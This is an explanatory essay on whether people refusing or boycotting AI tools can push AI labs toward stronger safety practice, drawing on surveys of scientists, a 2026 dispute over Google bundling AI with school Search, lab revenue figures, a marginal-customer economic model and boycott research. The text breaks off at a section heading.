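# Do individual refusals to use AI tools change how AI companies handle safety?

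## What counts as refusing an AI tool, and who refuses?

Generative AI tools produce text, code and images on request. A few companies, usually called labs, develop the leading general-purpose models behind them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Many people who could use these tools choose not to. Some think the tools make their work worse, some object to the energy the models consume or to the way companies gather training data, and some think the labs are careless with a dangerous technology. Whether these refusals change how labs handle safety is an open question.

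### Kinds of refusal

The broadest term is *abstention*, which means choosing not to use a tool one could use, with or without making a demand. A translator who tries a chatbot, dislikes the drafts and goes back to working unaided is abstaining, even though nobody at the lab hears about it and the translator doesn't care whether they do.

A *boycott* is an organised refusal to use a company's product, which participants intend to end if the company meets a demand. For example, two hundred subscribers might cancel in the same week and announce that they will come back once the company publishes its safety tests. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT is another example.

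A *holdout* is a person who keeps abstaining from a technology after most peers have adopted it, whatever the motive. For example, a bookkeeper who reconciles accounts by hand is a holdout if everyone else in the office uses an AI assistant for the job, but wasn't one before they started using it.

A *conditional refusal* is one that the refuser would drop if the company changed a stated practice. For example, a parent might keep a chatbot off a child's tablet until the maker adds working protections for minors.

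The terms overlap. Anyone who sincerely joins a boycott is refusing conditionally, but people can also refuse conditionally on their own, as the parent does. The bookkeeper may have a condition too, or may just enjoy doing the arithmetic. Whether a refusal is conditional matters a good deal to a lab, because concessions won't win back someone who would stay away regardless.

Some non-users fit none of these terms because they have not refused anything. They have never heard of the tool, cannot afford it, have not had time to learn it, or work for an employer who blocks it. Counting all non-users as refusers therefore overstates how common refusal is.

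### What safety practice covers

*Safety practice* is what a lab does to prevent harm from its models. It includes testing a model before release, building safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, limiting what customers may do with the model, disclosing test results and accidents, and delaying or withholding a release.

Many complaints about AI companies fall outside that definition. Artists and writers may want a company to ask before training on their work, respect their copyright, or share the proceeds. Environmental critics want AI to use less energy and water. A lab could license every book in its training data, pay every illustrator, run entirely on wind power, and still release an untested model. Progress on these complaints is therefore poor evidence of progress on safety, and vice versa. A claim that refusers made AI safer needs evidence of a change in testing,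 safeguards, limits, disclosure or release.

The line between safety and other concerns is sometimes unclear. A rule that keeps young children from using a chatbot is a safety practice because it limits use, even if the parents who asked for it were mostly worried about homework. Some privacy concerns are also about safety, since a safeguard against a model leaking personal details prevents a harm from the model, but a complaint about who owns the chat logs is closer to an objection about consent.

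### How a refusal might work

A refusal could reach a lab's decisions by way of money, by way of data and labour, or by way of norms.

The most obvious way to refuse an AI tool is to stop paying for it, as when people cancel subscriptions or an organisation takes its contract elsewhere. How much this hurts the company depends partly on *marginal customers*, people so close to indifferent between buying and not buying that a small change can tip them. It also depends on *substitution*, meaning whatever replaces the product. A refuser who switches to a rival's chatbot moves income from one lab to another, which may be more careful or less. A refuser who goes back to an older tool, or to nothing, takes income out of the AI industry. A refuser who only ever used the free version takes away very little income.

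Labs also depend on other people's data and on the engineers they employ. They train models on published work and may train them on users' conversations. In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete data that a company needs to train or run its systems. Employees can similarly withhold labour by declining to work on a product.

Refusals can also work by changing norms, but more slowly. If enough teachers or editors treat AI use as embarrassing, their colleagues may use it less, and employers, legislators and the lab's own recruits may eventually notice. Someone who was never a customer and has no data the lab wants can still hope to have an effect this way.

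An opposing view is that refusers only give up influence. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, leaving an organisation, from *voice*, staying and complaining. A teacher who refuses all AI tools does not report their failures to the company and may not get a seat on the committee that writes the school's AI policy. The company keeps adjusting its product to the remaining users, who minded least. Both views can be true of different refusers.

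Showing that a refusal changed a lab's safety practice requires evidence that the change would not have happened without it. A *concession*, a change that meets at least part of a protest's demand, may seem to be such evidence, but a lab may announce as a concession something it had already planned. Timing by itself is also weak evidence, because labs revise their policies often and face pressure from lawsuits, regulators, competitors and their own researchers at the same time. The case is stronger if rivals that faced no refusal left their policies alone, or if the lab made the change only in the market where people were refusing. Internal documents or testimony citing the refusal as a reason would be stronger still.

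Refusal can also lead a company to change for the worse. For example, the company may make its tools harder to refuse, and a fair count of refusal's effects has to include such cases.

### Who refuses, and why

Usage rates don't measure refusal. A nationally representative survey found that 65% of academic scientists in the United States used AI in their research at least some of the time. Roughly a third did not, but the figure doesn't show whether they objected to AI, tried it and were unimpressed, or never got round to trying it.

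In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write code for their research, and asked those who didn't use AI tools why not (*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, 2025). They recruited through mailing lists and online communities, including a list of 18,851 University of Michigan staff with "research" in their job titles. The convenience sample was lopsided, with 843 of the 868 working in the United States, nearly all at universities, and graduate students forming the largest group. About a quarter did not regularly use AI tools for programming, including people who had never tried them and people who had tried them and given up.

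Non-use varied across groups. Students used the tools most, and people with more years of programming experience used them slightly less (correlation −0.12). Computer scientists used them much more than researchers in other fields did. Women reported somewhat less use than men, but the overall test for gender differences fell just short of statistical significance, so this difference may be due to chance.

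O'Brien and colleagues then asked the non-users to explain themselves in their own words. They received 210 answers and sorted them by theme, and one answer could count under several themes. The commonest were these:

| Reason for not using AI to program | Answers (of 210) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It would keep me from building my own skills | 45 | 21.4% |
| Ethical concerns | 45 | 21.4% |
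| I have no need of it | 42 | 20.0% |
| It saves no time, or costs time | 41 | 19.5% |
| Its code is inaccurate or unreliable | 40 | 19.0% |
| My existing tools do the job | 21 | 10.0% |
| I do not know the tools well enough | 19 | 9.0% |
| Privacy | 10 | 4.8% |
| I enjoy writing code myself | 9 | 4.3% |
| Learning the tool takes too long | 9 | 4.3% |

People would say much of this about any new product. Those who find the tool slow, inaccurate or unnecessary will start using it if it improves enough, and no change in a lab's safety practice would affect their decision. Some probably have started already. O'Brien and colleagues note that their respondents made little use of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and that such tools have advanced a lot recently, so complaints about accuracy from the summer of 2025 have presumably lost some of their force. Improvement doesn't weaken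 the worry about skills, because a better tool leaves a learner with even less to practise on.

Ethics ties for first place, but the breakdown is less promising for anyone who hopes that refusals carry a message to the labs. Of the 45 answers that raised ethics, 25 mentioned the environment, 24 objected to AI companies and their practices, and 13 expressed a general mistrust of AI systems. A handful worried about bad code spreading, professional standards or the loss of skills across the field. There is no separate category for safety. The nearest is the one about company practices, which mixes one scientist's accusation of "highly immoral practices" with complaints that training a model is theft or breaks copyright.

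Even if all 24 of those answers had been about safety practice, which they plainly were not, they would have come from under 3% of the 868 scientists in the sample. I would not rely heavily on the exact figure, because people writing a sentence or two in a text box tend to give the first reason that comes to mind, and someone with a secondary worry about safety may not have mentioned it. O'Brien and colleagues also asked only non-users this question, so they could not identify scientists who use the tools but feel guilty about it.

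Some of these refusals require little sacrifice. One scientist judged that the environmental and social harms of AI tools outweighed "the small amount of time they would save me". Refusing would be a harder choice for the same scientist if a tool saved a day a week.

A French survey does more to separate refusing from merely not using. Between February 2024 and July 2025 Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'auto-efficacité numérique comme fondement d'un cadre d'usage des IA génératives*, collected usable answers from 265 academics, whom she reached through professional networks. They fell into three groups:

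| Group | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use generative AI at work | 95 | 35.8% |
| Hold back for lack of time, training or knowledge | 109 | 41.1% |
| Refuse deliberately | 61 | 23.0% |

Of the 265 respondents, 170 did not use AI, but only 61 of those, a little over a third, had decided against it. The others said things like "I'm going to get trained" or that they had not had time to look into it. Counting all 170 as refusers would nearly triple the number. The usage rate is probably out of date, since the earliest answers are from the start of 2024.

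Tali Otmani also measured how confident the academics felt with digital tools in teaching and assessment. Lack of confidence explains much of the reluctance among people who were holding back. They made up 25 of the 33 respondents with low scores on every part of the scale. Low confidence does not explain the deliberate refusers, since only 3 of the 61 scored low throughout and 57 were confident in some respects and less so in others. Otmani concludes that they are held back by their values rather than a lack of ability. That fits the numbers, though her "deliberate" group also includes people who simply saw no point in the tools, which is a fairly weak kind of value.

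Their stated reasons resemble the American ones. Some distrusted the output because the systems do not cite sources or make clear what is true. Some objected to the energy consumption. One did not want to help train AI, which amounts to a one-person data strike. Among all non-users, the most common reasons were a lack of perceived interest (30.0%) and a poor fit with their discipline (27.1%). Like the American survey, this one has no separate figure for concern about how labs test or restrict their models.

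Both surveys divide people into users and non-users, but many people use AI for some tasks and refuse it for others. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district that had encouraged its staff to use an AI platform for teachers. The teachers welcomed help with routine tasks but worried about handing over the intellectual and personal parts of the job, so they set their own limits. A teacher who lets a chatbot draft a worksheet but not comment on a child's essay is refusing one use of AI, but most surveys would count that teacher as a user.

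These samples cover only scientists and academics, who may not represent the public. A noticeable share of them deliberately refuse to use AI tools, but they rarely refuse over safety practices, or at least rarely volunteer that reason. ChatGPT was the main tool of 64% of the scientists who did use AI, but O'Brien and colleagues did not ask whether they paid for it, so it is unclear how much income a similar scientist withholds by not using it.

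### When the AI comes with the product

All of the above assumes a person can turn down the AI and keep everything else. But companies increasingly build AI into products people already use, which is a form of *bundling*, or selling or supplying two things only together. Someone who looks up a train time on Google may get an AI-written summary without having chosen it. In November 2026, a dispute over American schools showed how bundling affects refusal.

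In August Google opened the Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom, its platform for lessons and assignments, to school students of all ages. Until then only students 18 and older had it. Education Week (2026) reported that Gemini would stay off in districts that had switched it off for students. But according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI inside Google Search. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for children, had tested those search features and given them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The features completed all 180 homework assignments in the test and failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk.

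On November 3, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced new learning features for Search and Classroom and a new approach to school controls. Starting next year, Google will turn off several products for student accounts until school administrators turn them on. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) pointed out that these products include Search as well as Gemini. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) explained that schools that restrict the AI tools will also lose Search, and their students will see a message from the school that Search is unavailable.

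*Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google says it is giving schools more control. This is partly true, since schools previously could not turn off the AI in Search. Under the plan they can, and the AI is off by default. But turning off the AI also turns off Search, and few schools will want to do without a search engine they rely on.

Let *s* be the value a school puts on ordinary Search, and let *h* be the harm it expects from the AI features. If Google offered the two separately, any school with *h* above zero would refuse the AI and keep Search. With the two tied together, a school refuses only if *h* is greater than *s*. A school that expects some harm from the AI, but less than Search is worth to it, turns the package on. It would then appear in Google's figures as a school that accepted AI, although it would have refused given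 the choice. Bundling therefore reduces the number of refusals and hides how many people would like to refuse.

Schools can keep using Search while blocking its AI summaries. The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the country, introduced restrictions on AI in September and has reportedly used a third-party app to block the summaries, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*. If blocking takes *c* in money and staff time, it makes sense for a school with *h* greater than *c*, provided Search is worth more than *c* to the school. Blocking is easier for large districts with technical staff than for small ones, and it depends on the app continuing to work.

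The plan quickly drew opposition. On November 9, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts demanded that Google reverse it, arguing that the company should not use its dominance in school technology to force AI on students (CBS News, *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*). Parents and educators protested outside Google offices in six cities. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google and its parent company, gathered more than 540 signatures from employees and contractors for a petition asking Google to let schools have Search without AI. *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (Constantin, 2026) reported the petition on November 19, and two days later *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) put the number of employees above 550.

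The petition is voice, in Hirschman's sense, but its force comes from the possibility that schools will exit. The signatories did not threaten to stop work. They told their managers that cutting off Search "will not help persuade our users" and that schools might end up "shutting out Google products altogether". That would be a real loss for Google. Constantin cites an estimate that its Chrome operating system ran on 58% of the laptops and tablets shipped to American schools last year. But Google might also expect schools to stay, because a district whose pupils all work on its devices cannot leave over a search engine without a great deal of trouble.

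Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, thinks the districts' refusals prompted the plan. At a meeting on November 13, she called it a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" and said the timing was no coincidence, since the country's two largest districts had just taken a stand against AI. If she is right, refusal did change a lab's conduct, and for the worse from the refusers' point of view. The order of events is equally consistent with her explanation and with the possibility that the company, which had been extending AI to younger students since August, wanted one simple switch for all of it. The public statements do not establish which explanation is correct.

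The demand is partly about safety practice. Letting schools remove AI from Search would limit its use, and the failures over suicide risk are clearly a safety matter. Other objections concern cheating or a school's right to choose its own tools. Merod reported that by December 1, large school systems were taking a stronger stance. If Google backs down, the districts, the senator, the parents and the union will all have some claim to the credit, and the dates alone won't be enough to determine how much each contributed.

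## How does a refusal affect a lab's decisions about safety?

A refusal generally puts enough financial pressure on a lab to change its safety practice only if the lab could lose more income than the change would cost. How much it could lose depends on how it earns its income, and the big labs do so in quite different ways.

### How labs earn money

Labs have four main sources of income. Individuals subscribe to a chatbot, typically for $20 a month. Advertisers pay to reach people who use the free version. Companies sign contracts that cover their staff. Developers and companies also pay a set price per million *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

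Most of Anthropic's income comes from pay-per-use access. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus with American regulators to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the filing that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, roughly 80% of it from businesses paying by use. An amended filing in November added the third quarter. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts revenue for the first nine months at $26.3 billion from use (79%) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%). Anthropic has pledged to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

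OpenAI started the year with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays CNBC. Business revenue then doubled in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so the business share has probably risen since August. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, which brings in $3 billion a year according to 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

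| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $50 billion annualised, November 2026 | $33.2 billion, January to September 2026 |
| Largest source | Businesses, over half | Pay-per-use access, 79% |
| Other sources | Consumers, under half | Subscriptions, 21% |
| Advertising | About 6% of revenue | None |

*Annualised* revenue is recent sales projected over a whole year. The two companies' totals are not directly comparable because the companies record some sales through cloud providers differently (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind.

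One business can bring in as much revenue as thousands of individual subscribers. According to Sacra, just over 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. They averaged about $2.2 million each, as much as 9,000 people paying $20 a month. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so each was worth, on average, some nine million such subscriptions. Many of these contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice, so a large customer that cared about safety could act on it quickly. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

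### A simple model

Suppose a lab is considering a safety measure that would cost *C* dollars a year. *C* includes staff and computing, and also any profit lost from customers who dislike the measure. Let *n* be the number of customers who will leave if the lab does without the measure and stay if it adopts it, and let *m* be the yearly profit from each of them. A lab that cares only about profit adopts the measure if

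*n* × *m* > *C*

*n* includes only people whose refusal depends on what the lab does about safety. It excludes customers who would stay in either case, however worried they are, and people who would leave regardless.

For example, suppose 200,000 people have cancelled subscriptions worth $240 a year each, which loses the lab $48 million a year, ignoring for now the cost of serving them. With that same loss, the lab should adopt a safety measure costing $10 million a year if 30% of them would come back in return, because it would gain $14.4 million, but not if only 20% would, because it would gain $9.6 million.

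The lab also has to guess how many customers a change to its safety practices would keep or win back. People also cancel because of the price, because a rival has released a better model, or because they no longer use the product, and the lab can't tell these cancellations from protests by looking at the accounts. A boycott with a clear demand gives the lab a better idea of what would bring people back. But some who promise to return will have settled on a rival's product before the demand is met, and a lab that expects this will count them as lost. A credible threat to leave can therefore influence the lab more than leaving does.

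The cost *C* is very low for publishing the results of tests that a lab has already run, but it can be very high for turning away customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. That share amounts to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of those customers would presumably stay and follow the rules, so the company wouldn't lose all of that revenue. If it did, enforcement would pay for itself only if roughly 9 to 13 million subscribers at $20 a month credibly threatened to cancel.

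Delaying a release can also be expensive. If a new model would raise OpenAI's $50 billion annual revenue by a tenth, each month of delay would cost it a little over $400 million in sales. Customer refusals are much more likely to justify the cost of publishing a test report than the cost of a delay.

Real labs also care about things other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against the financial interests of shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic's leaders could therefore adopt a measure that loses money. It is less clear how far they would go. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus,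 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow down on its own.

If the leaders would give up *v* dollars of profit a year to have a safety measure, the lab adopts it when *n* × *m* + *v* > *C*. Refusals are therefore most likely to change the decision when the leaders nearly wanted to adopt the measure anyway. In those cases, it is also hardest to prove afterwards that the refusals made the difference.

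### Why the marginal customer counts

The economist Michael Spence analyzed a more general version of this problem in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) and showed that a firm sets product quality to suit its marginal customer rather than its average one.

Let *x* be the number of subscriptions a firm sells, *q* their quality, and *P*(*x*, *q*) the price at which exactly *x* people buy. That price equals what the marginal customer is willing to pay, because anyone who values the product less stays away. If producing all this costs *c*(*x*, *q*), the firm's profit is

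*x* × *P*(*x*, *q*) − *c*(*x*, *q*)

If the firm improves quality slightly without changing the number of subscriptions, it can raise the price only by the extra amount the marginal customer will pay for the improvement, written *P*<sub>q</sub>. It collects that amount from all *x* customers, so it keeps improving quality until *x* × *P*<sub>q</sub> equals the extra cost. Customers as a group gain *x* times the *average* extra amount they would pay. The firm therefore provides too little quality for the number of people it serves when the average customer values quality more than the marginal one does, and too much when the average customer values it less.

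A hypothetical chatbot has ten million subscribers, and adding a safeguard would cost the firm $8 million a month. Subscribers would pay an average of $2 more a month for the safeguard, or $20 million in total. But the marginal subscriber, the one closest to cancelling, would pay only 50 cents more. The firm can therefore raise its price by only 50 cents without losing subscribers. That would bring in $5 million a month, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the firm doesn't adopt it.

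The firm in Spence's model is a monopolist that charges everyone the same price. AI labs compete, and they often keep subscription prices fixed for long periods, so they would see the effect of a safeguard mostly in the number of subscribers. But the sales they gain or lose still come from people who are undecided about paying. A programmer who uses Claude all day, would pay $100 for it and worries a great deal about AI has very little influence as a customer, because the programmer will keep paying. Someone unsure whether the tool is worth $20 has more. Safety-minded people affect quality if they are common among undecided customers. If they leave for good, the undecided customers who remain will care less about safety on average, so refusers may be leaving the influence to those who stay.

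Many wavering business customers currently seem to be thinking about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes companies alarmed by their AI bills, and quotes one chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Labs can also lose customers by competing with them. Sacra mentions Spellbook, which makes contract-review software and reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A lab that listens to customers like these will cut prices and perhaps stay out of their markets, but it won't necessarily do more safety testing.

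### What a wave of cancellations costs

For a worked example, we can use two figures for cancellations in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, 200,000 and 2.5 million. The strength of the evidence for them is discussed in the account of that boycott. The larger figure is best treated as an upper bound, because people could join the campaign without having a subscription to cancel.

At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.1% of $50 billion. If 2.5 million people cancelled, it would lose $600 million, or 1.2%. The losses look bigger when compared with OpenAI's subscriber count or its 2025 revenue. It had just over 50 million subscribers in February, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy* (2026). Its revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13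 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

| | 200,000 cancel | 2.5 million cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue lost in a year | $48 million | $600 million |
| As a share of $50 billion | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| As a share of 2025 revenue | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| As a share of 50 million subscribers | 0.4% | 5% |
| Days of growth at the 2025 rate | 2 | 23 |

The last row shows the loss divided by the $9.4 billion that OpenAI added to its yearly revenue in 2025, or about $26 million a day. At that pace, the company would replace the revenue from 200,000 lost subscribers in about two days.

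These figures hold only if the cancellations last a full year and everyone was paying $20. They also measure revenue rather than profit. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI spends a similar share of revenue on serving ChatGPT subscribers, 200,000 cancellations would reduce its yearly profit by about $41 million. Heavy users on flat subscriptions cost more to serve, so a lab may even save money when some of them cancel.

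### Growth, investors and free users

A company that is still raising money has to think about how its figures look to investors. Annualised revenue is especially sensitive to cancellations. OpenAI calculates it from active subscriptions plus a projection of what customers will spend on usage (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). When a subscriber cancels, the figure immediately falls by a full year's payments, $240.

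The loss is also easier to notice when sales are flat. OpenAI ended November with the same annualised revenue as two months earlier, about 20% below its plan, which implies a plan of around $62 billion. Even 2.5 million cancellations would explain only about a twentieth of the shortfall, which insiders blamed on the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Still, OpenAI has more reason to worry about losing subscribers than it did when its revenue was growing rapidly.

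Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times its annualised revenue. At the same ratio, losing $48 million in annual revenue lowers the company's value by $1.2 billion, and losing $600 million lowers it by $15 billion. The same arithmetic applies to a safety measure that costs $48 million every year, which also makes the company worth less. The effect on valuation strengthens the refusers' position only if investors take the cancellations as a sign of more to come, or think that a scandal will put off large customers. They may, and Landymore describes OpenAI as struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. OpenAI can probably wait, though, because it held over $130 billion in cash at the end of September.

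Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. In February it had 900 million weekly users, about 18 for every subscriber. A commenter without a subscription asked in *Is now the time to Boycott Chat GPT?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, whether quitting would hurt OpenAI or help it, since the company would save on computing but might lose investors' trust.

A rough calculation suggests that losing one free user has little direct financial effect on the company either way. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year, spread over about a billion weekly users, is $3 per person. If serving a free user costs more than that, the company saves money when the user leaves. But free users sometimes become subscribers, and a large audience helps attract advertisers and investors. Someone who dislikes the company enough to consider a boycott, though, was probably not about to subscribe.

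### When computing capacity is scarce

A lab that is short of computing capacity may not lose all the revenue from a departing customer, although the calculations so far assume it does. Models run on specialised chips in data centres, and a lab without enough chips must limit how much customers can use, turn some away, or rent more chips at a high price. When a customer leaves, the lab can give the freed capacity to another, and if that customer pays as much for it, the lab loses nothing.

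Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 it needed more than it expected and spent $5 billion on computing at short notice, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts. A customer who left that summer would have let Anthropic rent a little less of it. If the customer paid $20 a month and used computing that cost $3 at ordinary prices but $9 at short notice, Anthropic would have lost $11 a month from the departure instead of $17.

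A lab with plenty of money and too few chips might use the computing capacity a refuser frees up to train its next model, rather than to serve another customer. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of the year, four times what it spent on serving customers. It also had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Someone who refuses because they think AI is developing too fast would not want the capacity to go to training, though the amount per person is tiny.

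The argument reverses if a lab has too much capacity, which is when a boycott would hurt it most. Once a lab has paid for chips that stand idle, serving one more subscriber costs it almost nothing, so losing one costs it nearly the full $20. By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, and it will owe much of this even if its customers use little. OpenAI may be closer than Anthropic to having excess capacity, since its sales are flat and it has reportedly committed to spending about $750 billion by the end of the decade.

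### Does one cancellation make a difference?

A successful boycott might have succeeded without any one of its members. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, mostly using meat as the example. A shopper who stops buying chicken is one of millions, so it seems unlikely that any farmer will raise fewer birds as a result.

Peter Singer argued in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980) that a single refusal to buy can matter even if most such refusals change nothing, and Shelly Kagan developed the argument in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most lost sales have no effect, but one in every 25 leads the butcher to order one crate fewer. A shopper who doesn't know how many others have bought chicken that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the smaller order by not buying, which would save 25 chickens. The expected effect is 25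 × 1/25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly.

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that this confuses the average effect of many shoppers with the expected effect of one. Supply chains have slack because shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers keep reserves, and producers respond to many things besides the last few sales. A shopper who knows this should think the chance of changing an order is far lower than the size of the crate suggests, and the expected effect may be close to zero.

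One reply is that firms adjust slack to their sales because slack costs money. A shop that keeps throwing chicken away will eventually order less, and any given lost sale may be the one that leads the manager to do so. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman, in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019), add that producers work in very competitive markets and that supply chains pass on information about demand fairly efficiently. The agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated in *Compassion by the Pound* (2011) that when someone gives up a pound of beef, production falls by only about 0.68 pounds, because the slightly lower price leads others to eat more. Such estimates describe whole markets, so they do not settle what effect one person has, but they make it hard to believe that the expected effect is near zero.

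Cancelling an AI subscription affects the seller more directly than not buying a chicken, because a lab has no unsold stock to absorb the lost sale. The cancellation shows up in its accounts straight away. But when computing is scarce, another customer uses the freed capacity, and executives may not distinguish a 0.1% fall in revenue from ordinary variation.

A boycott of an AI lab also usually has only one decision to influence. A butcher reorders every week, so a shopper is never far from some threshold, but a lab deciding on a particular safeguard may have only one, and a boycott can fall far short of it. Suppose the lab will adopt the safeguard if cancellations pass a certain number, and that the number of other people cancelling follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500,000. If the threshold is at the middle of the curve, one more cancellation has about a 1 in 1.25 million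 chance of changing the decision. If the safeguard would prevent $100 million worth of harm, the expected benefit is $80, or the price of four months' subscription. If the threshold is 2.5 million cancellations above the middle, the chance drops to about 1 in 340 billion, and the expected benefit is a small fraction of a cent. Someone deciding whether to join therefore needs some idea of how close the boycott is to succeeding, which general arguments about thresholds can't provide.

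I am more worried that the two refusals have different aims. Someone who gives up chicken wants farmers to raise fewer chickens, and lower sales lead to that directly. A person who cancels ChatGPT over safety wants OpenAI to test its models more carefully, which lower sales can bring about only if the company's leaders connect the lost sales to safety. They might instead cut prices, rush out a better model, or even cut the testing budget if money is very tight. This is another reason to attach a clear condition to a refusal.

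### Why customers pay too little for safety

The marginal customer would push labs in roughly the right direction if customers valued safety at its full worth and could see which labs provided it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, explains why this may not happen. In many industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make their products safe. With AI, customers may not be able to tell how safe a system is, and some harm may fall on people who never bought it. A lab that spends more on safety than its rivals may then lose ground to them. The paper concludes that labs may have to cooperate on safety, because competition could leave all of them spending too little.

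Using a model every day teaches customers much less about whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether the lab cut its tests short to meet a deadline, than about how well it writes and how often it gets facts wrong. Most of the published information comes from the labs. Independent ratings, such as the one Common Sense Media gave to Google's AI search features, could help if customers know about and trust them.

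The problem of harm to others would remain even if everyone were perfectly informed. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million worth of harm a year, of which 5% would fall on the lab's own 50 million subscribers. The benefit to each subscriber is ten cents. If subscribers think only of themselves, they will pay $5 million in total, and the lab will not adopt a measure worth five times its cost. If each would also pay a dollar a year to protect other people, the total is $55 million and the lab adopts the safeguard. A little altruism among many customers can therefore be enough, provided that the marginal customers share it.

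People sometimes pay to protect strangers, such as the farmers who grow their coffee. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested this in 26 American grocery stores (*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, 2015). The two most popular loose coffees sold almost 10% more with a Fair Trade label than with a label that made no ethical claim. When the experimenters raised the price of the labelled coffees, buyers of the more expensive one mostly accepted an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase.

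There is little direct evidence of this kind about AI. Surveys in which people say they want safer AI do not show what they would give up for it, and people who switch from one $20 chatbot to another give up almost nothing. A better test would let subscribers choose, with their own money, between two versions of the same assistant, one of which is more expensive or slower but has independently checked safeguards. Until someone runs that test, the coffee results are a reason to expect that some people would pay a small premium if they had a label they trusted, though AI models do not yet have one as familiar as Fair Trade.

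Businesses have stronger reasons to pay for some kinds of safety, because a model that leaks their files or deletes a database harms them directly. Mowshowitz lists trouble over data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. Large customers may therefore do a good deal to make models more reliable and better at protecting private data. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a pandemic that someone else might start with a chatbot's help.

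## When have consumer boycotts changed what companies do?

Few boycotts have targeted AI labs, so most of the evidence on what boycotts achieve comes from boycotts of other companies. Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, produced much of it. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), he and his research assistants searched five national newspapers for American boycotts of publicly traded companies that began between 1990 and 2005. They found 133 boycotts of 189 targets, and King had enough data to analyse 177 of the targets. Religious grievances were the most common (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%). Only 9% of the boycotts were about problems with a product, the category closest to a complaint about safety.

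### How often companies concede

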